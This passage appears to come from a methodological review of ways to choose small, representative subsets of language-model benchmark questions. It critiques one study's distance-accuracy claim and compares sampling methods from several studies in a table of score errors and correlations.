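Li and Xiong conclude that distance correlates with score accuracy, but that the correlation is "not absolute". Clustering gave larger score errors than the other two methods, and at sample sizes of 12% and above it also gave the largest distance. But samples chosen by annealing, which they consider more reliable than random choice, were slightly farther from the benchmark than random samples at five of the six sizes.

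The difference between random choice and annealing is under half a percent throughout. This is expected, because the researchers allowed at most 100 swaps and even the smallest sample has about 700 questions, so most of an annealed sample is still the random sample it started from. The only real contrast is therefore between clustering and the other two methods. Clustering gives its questions unequal weights, and it is unclear from the paper whether the distance was calculated with them. If it wasn't, some of clustering's extra distance comes from wrong proportions that the weighted score would have corrected.

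The distance and the score error both fall as the sample grows, but this is weak evidence of a link, because the sample's own questions count at distance 0. The last row of the table divides the random sample's distance by the share of questions outside the sample, which gives the average distance for those questions, assuming that the distance is of order 1. This average falls by only 4% between the smallest sample and the largest, while the typical chance error of a random sample's score falls by a factor of about 3.6.

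Distance and score error are correlated across sample sizes largely because both depend on sample size. The evidence comparing methods at the same sample size comes from one comparison on one benchmark. A better test would take many samples of equal size, record the distance and score error of each, and check whether closer samples give more accurate scores for models that weren't used to choose the samples.

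### The studies side by side

The table compares samples of equal size, with the random sample's figure second in each pair. The figures from Zhang and colleagues and from Bowyer and colleagues are for models similar to the earlier ones. A dash means the study's main results don't include the comparison.

| Study and method | Closeness measured in | Earlier models' scores used | Sample size | Score error, chosen and random | Correlation across models, chosen and random |
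|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, facility location | Text | To tune one setting | 80 of 61,498 | 0.050 and 0.084 (relative) | – |
| The same | Text | To tune one setting | 200 of 61,498 | 0.053 and 0.079 (relative) | – |
| Yao and colleagues, farthest-first | Text | No | 80 of 61,498 | 0.139 and 0.084 (relative) | – |
| Kjorvezir and colleagues, independent sets | Text | To compare settings | 932 over four benchmarks | 2.7–4.8 and 1.5–3.0 points | 0.983 and 0.986 (rank) |
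| Gan and colleagues, clustering | Text | No | 50 of about 16,000 | – | 0.88 and 0.86 (Pearson) |
| Gan and colleagues, combined clustering | Text, sound and earlier results | Yes | 50 of about 16,000 | – | 0.93 and 0.86 (Pearson) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Anchor Points | Earlier results | Yes | 50 per benchmark | 4.9 and 4.8 points | – |
| Bowyer and colleagues, Anchor Points | Earlier results | Yes | 10% of each benchmark | 3.8 and 2.8 points | 0.74 and 0.77 (Kendall) |
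| Bowyer and colleagues, relevance and redundancy | Not chosen for closeness | Yes | 10% of each benchmark | 1.5 and 2.8 points | 0.84 and 0.77 (Kendall) |
| Li and Xiong, clustering | Earlier results | Yes | 5% to 40% of MMLU | Larger than random | – |
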